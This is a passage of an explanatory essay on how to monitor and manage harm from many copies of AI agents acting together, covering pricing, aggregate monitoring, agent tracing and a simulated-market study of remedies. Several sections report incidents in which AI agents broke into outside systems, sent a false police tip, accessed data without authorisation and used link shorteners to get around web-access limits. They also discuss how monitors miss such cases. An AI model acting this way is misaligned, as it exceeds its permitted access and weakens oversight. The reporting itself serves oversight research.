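Prices can also arise without a planner, when sellers raise them in response to demand. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated this in a freight market with 50 shippers, each run by a language model, and 20 carriers. Every day for 30 days, each shipper had one load to send and ranked three carriers. The load went to the first carrier on its list with enough capacity left. Carriers that turned work away raised their prices the next day, and customers' ratings of the carriers built up over time.

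On the first day, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all favoured the same carrier when given the same market. The three most popular carriers together received 79 per cent of first choices on average. This share fell steadily over the following week and settled at about 42 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for random choices.

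With this correction, the average price shippers paid rose from 0.53 to 0.96, and their gain from trading halved. Unlike a Pigouvian charge, the higher price depended on excess demand rather than a calculation of harm, and the carriers kept the money.

Ezaki and colleagues conclude that capacity limits were the main reason the crowd dispersed, while prices determined how quickly it did. When they made prices respond at a half or a fifth of the usual rate, the crowd took longer to leave the favourite carrier, but by day 30 that carrier's share was about the same as at the usual rate. This is suggestive, but they never switched the price response off. Even at the slowest rate, a carrier with room for 70 tons that received 37 first choices averaging 16 tons each would raise its price by about 15 per cent overnight.

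A comparison in the same study gives the clearest evidence that pricing needs buyers who differ. When one fixed formula chose for all 50 shippers, with every carrier visible, only 23 per cent of loads got a carrier, compared with about 90 per cent when language models chose. The formula included price, but it gave every shipper the same three carriers, so a price change could only move all the shippers together. The language models each had one of five priorities, such as low cost or reliability. In the final week of one run, shippers that put cost first paid 0.50 on average, while those that put reliability first paid 1.48.

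Showing each carrier's remaining capacity worked better than relying on prices to spread shippers out. It lowered the top three carriers' final share to 29 per cent, compared with 46 per cent in the comparison runs, and roughly doubled the shippers' gain. Each shipper could see what earlier ones had left, which largely prevented the initial pile-up. Mixing the three companies' models made no clear difference, which is consistent with the models all favouring the same carrier on the first day.

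Shorter lists also helped in most cases. When each shipper saw a random selection of ten carriers or fewer, the choices made by OpenAI's model never became very concentrated, because the shippers were choosing from different lists. The choices made by Anthropic's model stayed dispersed even when shippers saw all 20 carriers.

These runs used small commercial models, one style of prompt and usually only five simulated markets per setting, and the carriers' reliability had no effect on whether a load arrived. The exact shares could easily differ elsewhere, but the contrast between shippers who all use one formula and shippers with different priorities follows from the limited capacity.

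### What a charge requires

Setting the charge requires an estimate of the harm. The estimate can be rough when values vary widely and harm rises gradually. In the running example, if the charge is 4 instead of 5, 600 copies act and the net benefit is still 2,400. The estimate must be much more accurate if the harm has a threshold or the values are closely similar.

The developer may not need to know what each user is willing to pay. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (2025) describes road tolls that depend only on the total traffic on each route. The planner still has to know how the value of time varies across the population, but not each driver's value.

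The charge must also fall on the copy that caused the harm. *The AI Layoff Trap* points out that to tax automation, the authorities would have to observe how much each firm automates. A developer can't charge a competitor's copies, so the bank or booking site may be better placed to charge them, as with a cap.

Finally, the copies have to respond to the charge as intended. In tests of booking agents, *PriceBench* (2026) found that two small models did not respond usefully to price. Of the 21 that preferred lower prices, ten responded to the dollar difference, ten responded to the percentage difference, and one was too close to classify. A $5 fee would therefore matter equally to the first ten at any price, but would matter much less to the second ten on an $800 booking than on a $100 one.

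Other features of a choice can outweigh the price. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), doubling a product's price only modestly affected how often shopping agents chose the cheaper alternative. When prices and ratings matched, a line such as "This product is a best seller!" or an added offer shifted the choices of most models by 10 to 60 percentage points on average.

A role written into the prompt can make agents ignore payoffs. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, had four small models play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in games about pollution. In some games, polluting gave each player the highest payoff. Agents with a described role almost never settled on that outcome, even when they could see all the payoffs. Without the descriptions, and with the payoffs visible, two of the four models settled on it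 in 65 to 90 per cent of cases. Ignoring the payoffs happened to be better for the environment here, but such agents may also ignore a charge for polluting.

*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of farmers sharing a river. Pigouvian taxes changed the farmers' behaviour more than instructions to be altruistic or balanced did, but the taxes applied in a version where conventional software calculated the farmers' best strategies. The result therefore shows that taxes work on agents that maximize their payoffs, but not that language models maximize theirs.

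Run-time fines have worked on language models. In *Institutional AI* (2026), agents competed in a simulated market where they could profit by quietly restricting supply. A monitoring system that issued warnings and fines cut severe collusion from 50 to 5.6 per cent of runs, while written rules alone left it at 44.4 per cent. These fines punished forbidden conduct, so the agents could obey by avoiding it. A Pigouvian charge has to produce a more precise result, in which about half the copies keep acting and the right half stop.

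Code outside the model could make that comparison more reliable. Each copy would report what the action is worth to its user, and the code would block the action if that value was below the charge. But if the charge is only internal points and the user pays nothing, copies have as much reason to exaggerate the value as they do to exaggerate urgency when permits go to urgent cases.

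## Monitoring what the copies do in total

Random draws, caps and charges all depend on numbers that no single copy has, such as how many other copies are running and how many have already acted. A central monitor collects these numbers from the copies, or from the bank or booking site they use, and adds them up. The monitor doesn't stop or delay any copy, so users keep the full benefit of its actions.

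To be useful, it has to track how many copies take each kind of action, how widely that number varies compared with independent choices, and the state of whatever the copies jointly affect. A check on one copy provides none of these. In the running example, the first two readings separate four situations:

| Average number acting | Typical swing (standard deviation) | What the copies are doing |
|---|---|---|
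| 500 | 16 | The right number act, independently |
| 500 | 52 | The right number act, but partly together |
| 900 | 9 | They choose independently, but too many act |
| 1,000 | 0 | Every copy always acts |

The third reading determines whether a situation is dangerous. A bank with cash for 600 withdrawals is safe in the first row. If a busy week leaves it with cash for only 450, it fails almost every time in that same row.

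*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) compared such readings in 240 simulated economies where automated agents managed clients' savings. It used the first half of each simulation to forecast how far the agents' joint trading would push prices down in the worst weeks of the second half. In the economies held out for testing, the correlation between the agents' trades explained only 1 per cent of the variation in these losses. The typical swing in their total trades explained 35 per cent, and an index that also used the market's volatility and its sensitivity to large sales explained 56 per cent. Correlation alone is a poor guide because agents can trade alike in tiny amounts. The index had an advantage, though, because its formula follows the simulation's rule for how trades move prices.

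### A correlation that pairs of copies hide

In the second row of the table, the correlation between any two copies is only 0.01, so they agree 50.5 times in 100, compared with 50 for independent copies. Someone who compared one pair each morning would need about 78,000 mornings, or more than 200 years, to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the difference, even if they accepted a 1 in 20 risk of a false alarm. Someone who knows that the total should average 500 has a more than 80 per cent chance with just three mornings' totals. This works because the total's squared distance from the average reflects all 499,500 pairs of copies.

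The monitor can also estimate the correlation without knowing which copies acted. If V is the variance of the daily total, rearranging the earlier variance formula gives

r = [V/(np(1 − p)) − 1]/(n − 1).

For example, suppose the variance is 2,750, while independent copies would give 250. The ratio is 11, so r is 10/999, or about 0.01. If the daily totals follow a bell curve, an estimate of V from T of them is typically off by a fraction √(2/T). After 100 mornings this is 14 per cent, so the estimate of r is 0.01, give or take 0.0016.

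Regular patterns in the total can look like correlation among the copies. If customers withdraw more money on payday, the total varies even when their copies choose independently on any given date. The bank can prepare for payday, so the monitor should compare each total with what is normal for that date.

Past totals can also miss a rare panic. Suppose that each morning there is a 1 per cent chance that all the copies follow one shared coin flip, and that otherwise they choose independently. The correlation is again exactly 0.01, but there is a 37 per cent chance that no shared flip occurs in 100 mornings. The monitor would then wrongly conclude that the copies always choose independently.

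### Pooling totals across firms

A firm that sees only its own copies can miss most of the correlation. Suppose ten firms each run 100 copies, and any two copies have a correlation of 0.01. Each firm's total typically swings by 7, compared with 5 if the copies were independent. The combined total swings by 52, compared with 16 for independent copies, because more than four fifths of its variance comes from pairs of copies at different firms.

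Firms can add up their totals without revealing them, using a technique called secure aggregation. In a simple version, each pair of firms agrees on a secret random number, which one firm adds to its total and the other subtracts. Each figure is then meaningless on its own, but the random numbers cancel out when someone adds up all the figures.

Someone who knows what all the other clients did could still work out what the remaining client did from the combined total. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding enough random noise to hide any one client's contribution. A number called ε sets how strict the protection is. Apart from a tiny chance of failure, adding or removing one client can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 0.5, the strictest setting Kohli tested, the factor is about 1.65.

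Kohli's protocol combines the two techniques. Each platform converts its clients' net trades to a common scale, on which each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, limits extreme values, and adds up the results. Secure aggregation then gives the supervisor only the market-wide total plus noise. If N is the number of clients and S is this noisy total, the effective number of independent deciders is

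N²/(average of S² − variance of the noise).

The median error was 0.2 per cent for 100,000 clients and 0.002 per cent for 10 million, using 1,260 daily totals (about five years of trading) and the strictest privacy setting. The error shrinks because the noise needed to hide one client stays the same size while the clients' common movement grows with their number.

These errors include only the effect of the noise. Chance variation over 1,260 days adds an error of about 4 per cent by the √(2/T) rule, however many clients there are. Each agent in Kohli's simulation also represented many clients, so the simulation did not contain 10 million separate ones.

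Results are much worse for small populations. For a count of yes-or-no actions, Kohli's formula implies noise with a standard deviation of about 270 at the same privacy setting, which would hide a swing of 52 among 1,000 copies. With the same correlation, the swing among 100,000 copies would be about 5,000, which is easy to detect.

Acting on a single day's total also requires more clients than estimating an average over five years. Kohli used the noisy totals to trigger a breaker that limits trading. At the strictest setting, the noise triggered the breaker on an extra 23 days in 100 with 100,000 clients, but on no extra days with 10 million.

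Secure aggregation also makes it hard to catch a firm that reports a false total, since nobody else can inspect its figure. Kohli's analysis assumes that the platforms follow the protocol.

### How AI companies analyse their own traffic

Sums help only with actions that someone has decided to count. To find patterns that nobody expected, AI companies can analyse conversations in bulk. In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a tool for this. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details, then software groups similar summaries and a model describes each group. Analysts see descriptions of groups that include enough different users, and don't have to read the conversations. This minimum group size does not give the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy. Clio helped uncover a network of accounts that were producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation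 broke the company's rules.

Companies also look for deliberate misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in seven areas, including fraud and influence campaigns, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic shared its findings with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

One of these areas, illicit distillation, involves aggregate harm. A rival collects a model's answers and uses them to train its own model. One answer reveals little about the model, but a campaign spread over a network of fraudulent accounts can copy much of its ability. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data collected by around 90 to 99 per cent. That figure is hard to check, because a company can directly measure only the collection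 it detects.

### Tracing agents to their owners

A bank that notices 700 withdrawals by AI agents may not know who runs them. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, explain that the evidence is split between two parties. The affected service can observe what an agent does but not which account is behind it. The company hosting the model has logs linked to accounts, but can't easily tell which of its many sessions caused the trouble. They propose connecting the two with a marker, or canary:

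1. An authorized body, such as a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive text where the agent will read it, for instance an invented reference code in a support message.
2. The agent passes the text to its model, so the code enters the hosting company's logs.
3. The authorized body sends the company the code and a narrow time window.
4. The company searches its logs and finds the account.

Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection when the owner is not trying to hide. Owners who are trying to hide can use software to reword everything before it reaches the model, which would remove the code. For these cases, the researchers use features that the agent needs for its task, such as a combination of topic and tone in a phone call, so removing them makes the agent worse at its job. The method does not cover agents whose owners run the model on their own computers.

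When 1,000 customers each make one ordinary withdrawal, no single account is to blame, but tracing could still show which developer to contact. If a bank puts a unique code in each of 50 agents' sessions and 40 of those codes appear in one company's logs, that company probably hosts about 80 per cent of the traffic.

The need for such a link became clear in 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its own tests. According to Chocron and colleagues, the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* that outside researchers found OpenAI's agents on more than a dozen obscure websites, which raised further questions about OpenAI's monitoring.

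### How long a false police tip went unnoticed

On 18 July 2026, a copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 used a Philadelphia police website to submit a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police did not know until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

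Claude's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. One false tip did little harm, but every copy with those instructions had the same gap, so many could have sent false tips before anyone noticed. A daily count of forms submitted to police websites could have revealed the problem at once, if someone had thought to keep one.

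Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes three other kinds of unintended action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data without the required token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Some of the affected websites belonged to U.S. federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal.

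That judgement covers the cases found so far, but the danger from a large population depends on how often copies act this way. With a million runs a day, an action that occurs once in a million runs happens about once a day, and one that occurs once in a thousand runs happens about 1,000 times a day. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic did not disclose the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected.

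A review of transcripts that began in July and was still going on in October found most of the cases. An earlier part of this work shows how easily a review can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorized access to outside systems. The AI agents used to search for relevant transcripts missed some in which Claude had internet access. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January, among the missed transcripts.

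Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The result is reassuring about incidents that serious, but the search took place months after the first incident.

### Harm that outruns the monitor

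A monitor is useful only if someone can respond before the damage is done. Suppose agents make ten withdrawals a minute from the bank that can pay 600. The monitor raises an alarm once the total passes 300, and staff need 20 minutes to stop further withdrawals. If the monitor updates every 15 minutes, the total can reach

300 + 10 × (15 + 20) = 650

before they stop, and the bank fails. Updating every five minutes keeps the total to 550. At 100 withdrawals a minute, even a continuous reading would be too late, because another 2,000 customers could withdraw while the staff responded.

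An earlier alarm gives people more time but produces more false alarms. Checking many kinds of action also produces more false alarms. If a developer tracks 1,000 kinds and investigates every daily total that is more than three standard deviations from normal, chance alone will cause about three false alarms a day.

### A monitor with the same blind spots

Counting withdrawals takes little judgement, but checking a tax return takes a lot. If the monitor uses the same model as the copies, it may misread a tax rule the same way they did and approve all 1,000 faulty returns. Reviewing more returns would not help. A model from another company might catch the error, but different companies' models also share many mistakes.

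It is safer to include some checks that don't depend on a model's judgement. The tax office's rejection rate would reveal the misreading even if every model approved the returns, though only after some users had filed them. Anthropic's first scan for web addresses was another fairly simple check, but Claude then judged transcripts from its own model family. People could estimate how much the monitor misses by reading a random sample of the transcripts it approved.

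### Who sees the whole, and who should

Pooling totals works only if firms take part, and no central authority can require them to on the open internet. Reid and colleagues warn that the open internet is also where failures appear across the whole population. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach, 2026) argues that agents that behave well individually do not necessarily behave well as a group. The essay calls for investing as much in the conditions under which agents interact as in the agents themselves.

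A bank or booking site can count every firm's agents, but it can miss harm spread over many services. If agents move savings out of 100 banks at once, each bank may notice only a small rise in withdrawals while the banking system as a whole runs short of cash.

A monitor that covers all of them would hold valuable and sensitive information. Someone who learns of mass withdrawals before the public could profit by selling the banks' shares. Records of individual users' actions would be more dangerous, because a government could use them to find its critics, and thieves could steal them. Tracing also requires companies to keep logs that connect activity to accounts. Chocron and colleagues want companies to accept requests only from authorized bodies with a legitimate reason, limit how many requests those bodies can make, and record each one for audit.

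Private sums avoid much of this risk because they contain no individual records, but they cannot identify a faulty account. A supervisor could use sums for routine monitoring and ask for account records only after an alarm.

### What monitoring costs and what it changes

Counting takes little computing, since each action adds one number to a total. Having a model read every transcript takes far more. If reviewing a transcript takes a tenth as much computing as producing it, reviewing them all would add 10 per cent to the computing used. Reviewing only the 2 per cent that a simple scan flags, roughly the share in Anthropic's large search, would add 0.2 per cent plus the computing for the scan. Staff also have to investigate alarms, and users give up some privacy.

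Monitoring doesn't reduce the harm unless someone acts on the reading. When all 1,000 copies in the running example act, the monitor correctly reports a total of 1,000 and the net result is still 0. A warning that nobody enforces can also leave the most cautious worse off. In Bariach's example, 100 fishing boats get a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and only the ten that keep fishing come home with a catch.

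The response can also be too broad. After finding the unintended actions, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably detects them. This is a reasonable precaution for tests, but it would disrupt a service with many users.

Monitoring the total is much more useful when the developer uses it to adjust another remedy. Suppose a developer expects 1,000 copies and has each act with probability one half, but 2,000 are running. About 1,000 act on the first day, and the net result is close to 0. If the developer sees how many acted and lowers the probability to one quarter, about 500 act on the second day and the expected net result rises to about 1,248. This works only for harm that resets each day, like congestion on a booking site.

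## The remedies tested side by side in a simulated market

Kohli's simulated economies showed that the swing in agents' total trades is a better warning sign than their correlation. Kohli also used the model to compare six remedies under the same share prices, clients and opinions, so any difference in the results came from the remedy. They included more providers, more varied opinions, slower trading, varied triggers for selling and a circuit breaker. None involved charging agents for the harm they caused.

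### How the simulated market works

The standard version has 20 shares and 3,000 clients, whose agents together manage 5 per cent of the market. Kohli generated the prices by cutting the records of 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022 into blocks of about 20 days and reshuffling them. The agents run on models from five providers. The largest provider serves 80.5 per cent of clients, which matches one provider's share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026.

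Each simulated day has three steps:

1. Every agent forms an opinion of each share. Part of the opinion is common to all providers, part is specific to the agent's own provider, and part reflects the client's circumstances. The common part follows the correlation that Ross and colleagues found between trading models. Agents act on new opinions only when their clients talk to them, which happens more often after large market moves.
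2. Automatic rules check the portfolios. Half the agents have a volatility rule, which sells shares when prices swing too widely. Three in ten have a loss rule, which sells half of a client's shares once the client's savings have fallen 15 per cent from their peak.
3. The agents trade immediately, and their net buying or selling moves prices. The effect grows with the square root of the amount that other investors haven't yet absorbed, and these investors absorb 5 per cent of it a day.

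Kohli measures the danger by removing every price movement that would have happened without the agents. The main measure is the five-day fall caused by agents that the market exceeds only 1 per cent of the time. It averaged 1.95 per cent in one set of four standard runs and 1.41 per cent in another set of three. Because results vary so much between runs, a remedy could easily look good or bad by luck if it were tested on one set of price histories and compared with a baseline from another.

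Clients would value some steady annual return as highly as the uneven one they actually received after trading costs. The cost to clients is the change in that steady return.

### What each remedy achieved

A negative figure in the middle column means that the agents caused smaller falls. The margins are 95 per cent intervals.

| Remedy | Change in the worst agent-caused falls | Change in client welfare (basis points a year) |
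|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% ± 5 | +3 ± 22 |
| Opinions that depend more on the client | +6% ± 3 | +41 ± 13 |
| Strong noise added to each opinion | +12% ± 4 | −226 ± 26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% ± 6 | +40 ± 13 |
| Varied triggers for selling | −52% ± 6 | −2 ± 28 |
| Loose breaker | −27% ± 9 | −3 ± 27 |
| Tight breaker | −59% ± 8 | +58 ± 112 |
| Spread trades, varied triggers and a medium breaker | −63% ± 4 | +36 ± 34 |

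Noise was by far the worst remedy. It made agents keep changing their decisions, so they replaced the equivalent of the whole portfolio about 11 times a year instead of once. The trading costs and poorer choices took the equivalent of 2.26 per cent of clients' savings each year. Weaker noise cost less but had no clear effect on the falls.

The loose breaker acts when the agents' combined trades reach 30 per cent of a normal day's trading, and then limits them to 15 per cent. It was in force on 10 per cent of days. The tight breaker acts at 10 per cent and limits trades to 5 per cent. It reduced the falls more, but it was in force on 54 per cent of days, so it was more like a permanent cap than an emergency measure.

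The medium breaker, which acts at 20 per cent and limits trades to 10, reduced the falls by 35 per cent when used alone. It was in force on 14.6 per cent of days, or about 37 trading days a year. When Kohli also spread the trades and varied the triggers, the breaker was in force on only 0.7 per cent of days, or about two a year.

The effects of the three remedies partly overlap. Together they reduced the falls by 63 per cent, whereas they would have reduced them by about 76 per cent if each had removed its usual share of what the others left. Varied triggers alone achieved most of the combined reduction. A platform that could adopt only one remedy would do best to choose varied triggers, because the tight breaker reduces the falls slightly more but interferes constantly.

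### Why varied triggers work and varied opinions do not

An agent that prefers one company to another sells shares in the second to buy shares in the first. Even if thousands of agents share that preference, they take little money out of the market as a whole. The whole market falls only when agents sell shares for cash together, and in this model they do so mainly because of the automatic rules and the burst of trading that follows a large price move.

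The volatility rule makes clients with very different shareholdings sell the same proportion of their shares. It limits a portfolio's volatility to 20 per cent multiplied by the fraction of savings that the client normally keeps in shares. For a client with 60 per cent in shares, the limit is 12 per cent. If the market's volatility rises to 25 per cent, this client's portfolio has a volatility of 15 per cent, and the rule cuts the shareholding to 12/15, or four fifths, of its previous size. A bolder client with 90 per cent in shares has a limit of 18 per cent and a volatility of 22.5 per cent, which leads to the same cut. Both clients sell a fifth of their shares on the same day, whatever their agents think of the companies.

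Private coins work so well in the running example because they determine whether each copy takes the harmful action. In Kohli's market, the noise changes which shares an agent prefers, but the decision to sell for cash still comes from a rule that doesn't depend on the noise. Varying the triggers changes that decision directly. Kohli gave agents different volatility limits, loss thresholds and periods for estimating volatility, so some sell early and others late or not at all.

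Making opinions more personal even increased the falls slightly, because each price moves by the square root of the net amount bought or sold. If agents sell 4 units of each of two shares, each price falls by √4, or 2. But if they had earlier moved 16 units from the first share into the second, the first price would already be down by 4 and the second up by 4. Selling 4 units of each would then take the first to −√20, or −4.47, and the second to √12, or 3.46, an average fall of only 0.5. Crowded bets on particular companies therefore reduce the average fall in a general sale, and more varied opinions weaken this effect by making those bets less crowded.

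Kohli tested this explanation by making prices respond in proportion to sales. The link between similar opinions and smaller market falls then weakened, as it would if the explanation were right, but the margins of error overlap, so this is only suggestive evidence.

Varied opinions still help protect individual companies. Among agents with strong opinions, making those opinions vary more from agent to agent reduced price distortions between shares by 15 per cent but increased market-wide falls by 17 per cent. A regulator's choice would therefore depend on whether it was more concerned about one company's share price or the whole market.

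### Volatility rules and loss rules

To find out which remedy suits which rule, Kohli ran economies in which every agent had the volatility rule but not the loss rule, and then the reverse. Agents managed 10 per cent of the market in both cases.

| Rule that every agent follows | Trades spread over five days | Varied triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility rule | −19% ± 14 | −65% ± 20 |
| Loss rule | −34% ± 17 | −8% ± 12 |

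A simple calculation had suggested the opposite. Volatility estimates depend on squared price moves, so a fall split into five equal steps adds only a fifth as much to the estimate as the same fall in one step. Spreading sales should therefore help with volatility rules but do little for loss rules, because the total loss would be the same at either speed.

The calculation includes only the agents' reaction to price moves they cause themselves. In the full model, most volatility comes from ordinary news that every agent sees, which slower selling can't change. Varied triggers help because the agents then respond to the same news differently from one another.

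Loss rules already trigger at different points because clients hold different proportions of their savings in shares. A client with 90 per cent in shares loses 15 per cent of their savings when the market falls by about 17 per cent, but a client with 30 per cent in shares doesn't lose that much until the market has halved, so adding more variety changes little. But a loss rule sells half the client's shares at once, so slowing the sale gives other investors time to buy. Their buying alone would reduce the peak of a five-day sale by only about 10 per cent if prices moved in proportion to sales. Much of the improvement probably comes from the smaller fall triggering fewer loss rules.

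Slower trading also helped in a comparison with older automated advisers, which review each client once a month on different days. Given the same opinions, agents that check every portfolio daily and trade immediately caused market falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large. The staggered reviews kept clients from selling at the same time, although firms may have adopted them only for convenience.

### When one provider goes wrong

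Having more providers did nothing to prevent market-wide selling, but it helped when one provider had a fault. Kohli made one provider's agents too pessimistic for five days, as corrupted data might, and measured how far prices fell compared with the same economy without the fault.

| Provider's share of clients | Largest fall caused by the fault (basis points) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 105 |
| 40% | 67 |
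| 10% | 19 |

A fault that reached every provider caused a fall of about 122 basis points with the current unequal market shares and 128 with ten equal providers. Splitting up the market therefore gives no protection against a false story that all the models treat as true. Combining the three remedies, however, cut the fall from 122 to 64.

Even for separate faults, the main benefit of variety is a smaller worst case. If each of ten equal providers is as likely to fail as one provider serving everybody, faults happen ten times as often. Each fault would do 19 units of damage instead of 122, so the average damage would be 190 for every 122 under the single provider. Variety raises the average because damage grows more slowly than the share of clients affected.

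### How far to trust the simulation

Kohli is an independent researcher working alone, but has released the code and raw results so others can check the calculations. The more serious doubt is whether the model resembles real markets. Nobody yet has data on large numbers of such agents trading, so Kohli based the model's figures on surveys, older market research and experiments with language models.

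The combined remedies reduced the falls by between 59 and 70 per cent in 14 variations on those figures, including different price responses and different numbers of agents. Their effect on clients' welfare ranged from a loss of 103 basis points to a gain of 273, and was not clearly different from zero in any variation. The reduction in risk is therefore much better established than the small gain for clients in the main test.

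Kohli also replayed real crises with agents managing 10 per cent of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 fall of about 40 per cent by a further 8.6 percentage points. The combined remedies cut this to 2.5 points, but with a margin of 2.6 points either way. In the longer decline of 2008, the agents made the lowest point slightly less severe because they sold early and started buying again before the market reached it.

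The agents in the simulation follow formulas and are not language models. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that strategies written by language models varied less than people's and relied more on what shares were actually worth. Language-model agents might refuse to sell shares that had become cheap, or might all refuse together. This difference matters less for the automatic rules, which a real platform could well run as ordinary software outside the model.

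The simulation has no speculators who anticipate the agents' sales, and including them could also change the results. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research in which AI speculators could coordinate to exploit investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. A sale spread over five days might be easy to exploit, because anyone who recognised it on the first day could sell before the remaining sales. Sales with varied triggers would be harder to predict.

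### The crash of 1987

Kohli compares the agents to portfolio insurance, a method that large investors used in the 1980s to limit their losses. They followed a formula, selling as the market fell and buying back as it rose, often through futures contracts tied to a share index. On 19 October 1987, the US stock market fell 20 per cent. In stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a member of the official inquiry, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), recalls that such formulas covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares and that their promoters had sold the idea to too many investors.

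The rule made sense for each investor. Rubinstein's *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash* (1988) found that most programmes kept their clients above the promised minimum return, though many did worse than expected. The programmes had relied on cheap trading and on prices moving without sudden gaps, and they had neither during the crash.

Researchers and regulators disagree about how much the formulas contributed. In *The Crash of 1987*, Bookstaber (2017) blames their automatic selling, combined with the New York stock market being slower than the Chicago futures market. The US futures regulator (CFTC, 1988) concluded that a selling spiral could explain at most a brief adjustment between the two markets, which resulted from investors generally lowering their estimates of what shares were worth.

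The simulation provides little evidence about such spirals. If each 1 per cent fall triggers sales that cause a further fall of g per cent, the total fall is 1/(1 − g) times the original, so g = 0.5 doubles it and g = 0.8 multiplies it by five. Kohli estimated g at only 0.06, even in a harsh version where every agent had an automatic rule, agents managed a fifth of the market and prices moved in proportion to sales. The simulated danger comes mostly from many agents reacting to the same news, and their reactions to one another add little.

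The model also advances one day at a time, while the 1987 crash unfolded within hours. One portfolio insurer sold 13 blocks of 2 million shares, worth almost $1.1 billion in total, before its orders stopped at 2 pm, according to Financial History (2018). Selling in blocks within a day is very different from spreading a sale over a week. The crash is good evidence that a sensible rule can become dangerous when too many investors follow it, but it can't confirm the size of Kohli's effects.

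### What financial supervisors have found so far

Supervisors have warned about AI agents acting together but have not reported a market crisis caused by it. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, though herding was a possible one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The same month, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, listed market correlations among the risks that are particularly hard to monitor, because regulators lacked the data to detect them (Insurance Journal, *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up*, 2025).

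By November 2026 the warnings were more specific. Hall said trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and make it harder to trade (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Hall's committee considered how agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even when each agent worked as intended. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the committee still sees only limited use of agents in critical financial functions. In a survey of financial firms, 80 per cent used agents to support human decisions, but only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy.

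Many of these warnings concern reliance on a few providers. The European Central Bank found that shared technology can expose institutions to common risks even when they use it for different tasks (EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, 2026). Kohli's results support that concern for faults and misinformation. They also suggest that requiring more providers would not affect market-wide selling, so supervisors would also need to examine the automatic selling rules.

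*Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, describes experiments on which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden also raises the possibility of market-wide breakers or kill switches, and of building public policy goals into what agents try to achieve. The second idea resembles a penalty in training, which Kohli did not test.

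*Project Logos* (2026) could address the biggest gap in Kohli's study. The Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's central bank are building a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. They plan to compare these models with agents that follow fixed rules, and to investigate what makes their behaviour correlated.

### From share prices to bookings and withdrawals

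The lesson most likely to apply to other systems is to vary the step that causes the harm. If 1,000 booking agents all retry a failed request after exactly one minute, varying their waiting times will stop the surge of retries, but varying their opinions about hotels won't. Developers can look for this step in any system by checking which rule turns a shared signal into an action.

Spreading actions out also works for a booking site. If 200 of the 1,000 copies in the running example act on each of five days, each day brings a benefit of 1,000 and a harm of 200, so the net benefit over the five days is 4,000. Spreading out withdrawals helps a bank less. With 200 withdrawals a day, the bank that can pay 600 fails on the fourth day instead of the first, unless it uses the time to raise more cash.

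Varied opinions did nothing for Kohli's market, but that result depends on looking at the market as a whole. Moving money between shares doesn't change the total invested, just as moving savings between banks doesn't change the total in the banking system. A single bank can still fail if it loses its deposits, however. Varied opinions could help protect it, because agents who disagree about which bank is safest are less likely to empty the same one.

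Harm also grows with the number of agents in a way specific to this market. When the agents' share rose from 1 to 15 per cent, the falls they caused grew only from 62 to 216 basis points, because price effects follow a square-root rule. In the running example, harm grows with the square of the number acting, so 15 times as many copies would do 225 times as much harm. Kohli's percentages therefore can't be applied to a booking site or a bank, where cutting the largest surges could reduce harm far more.
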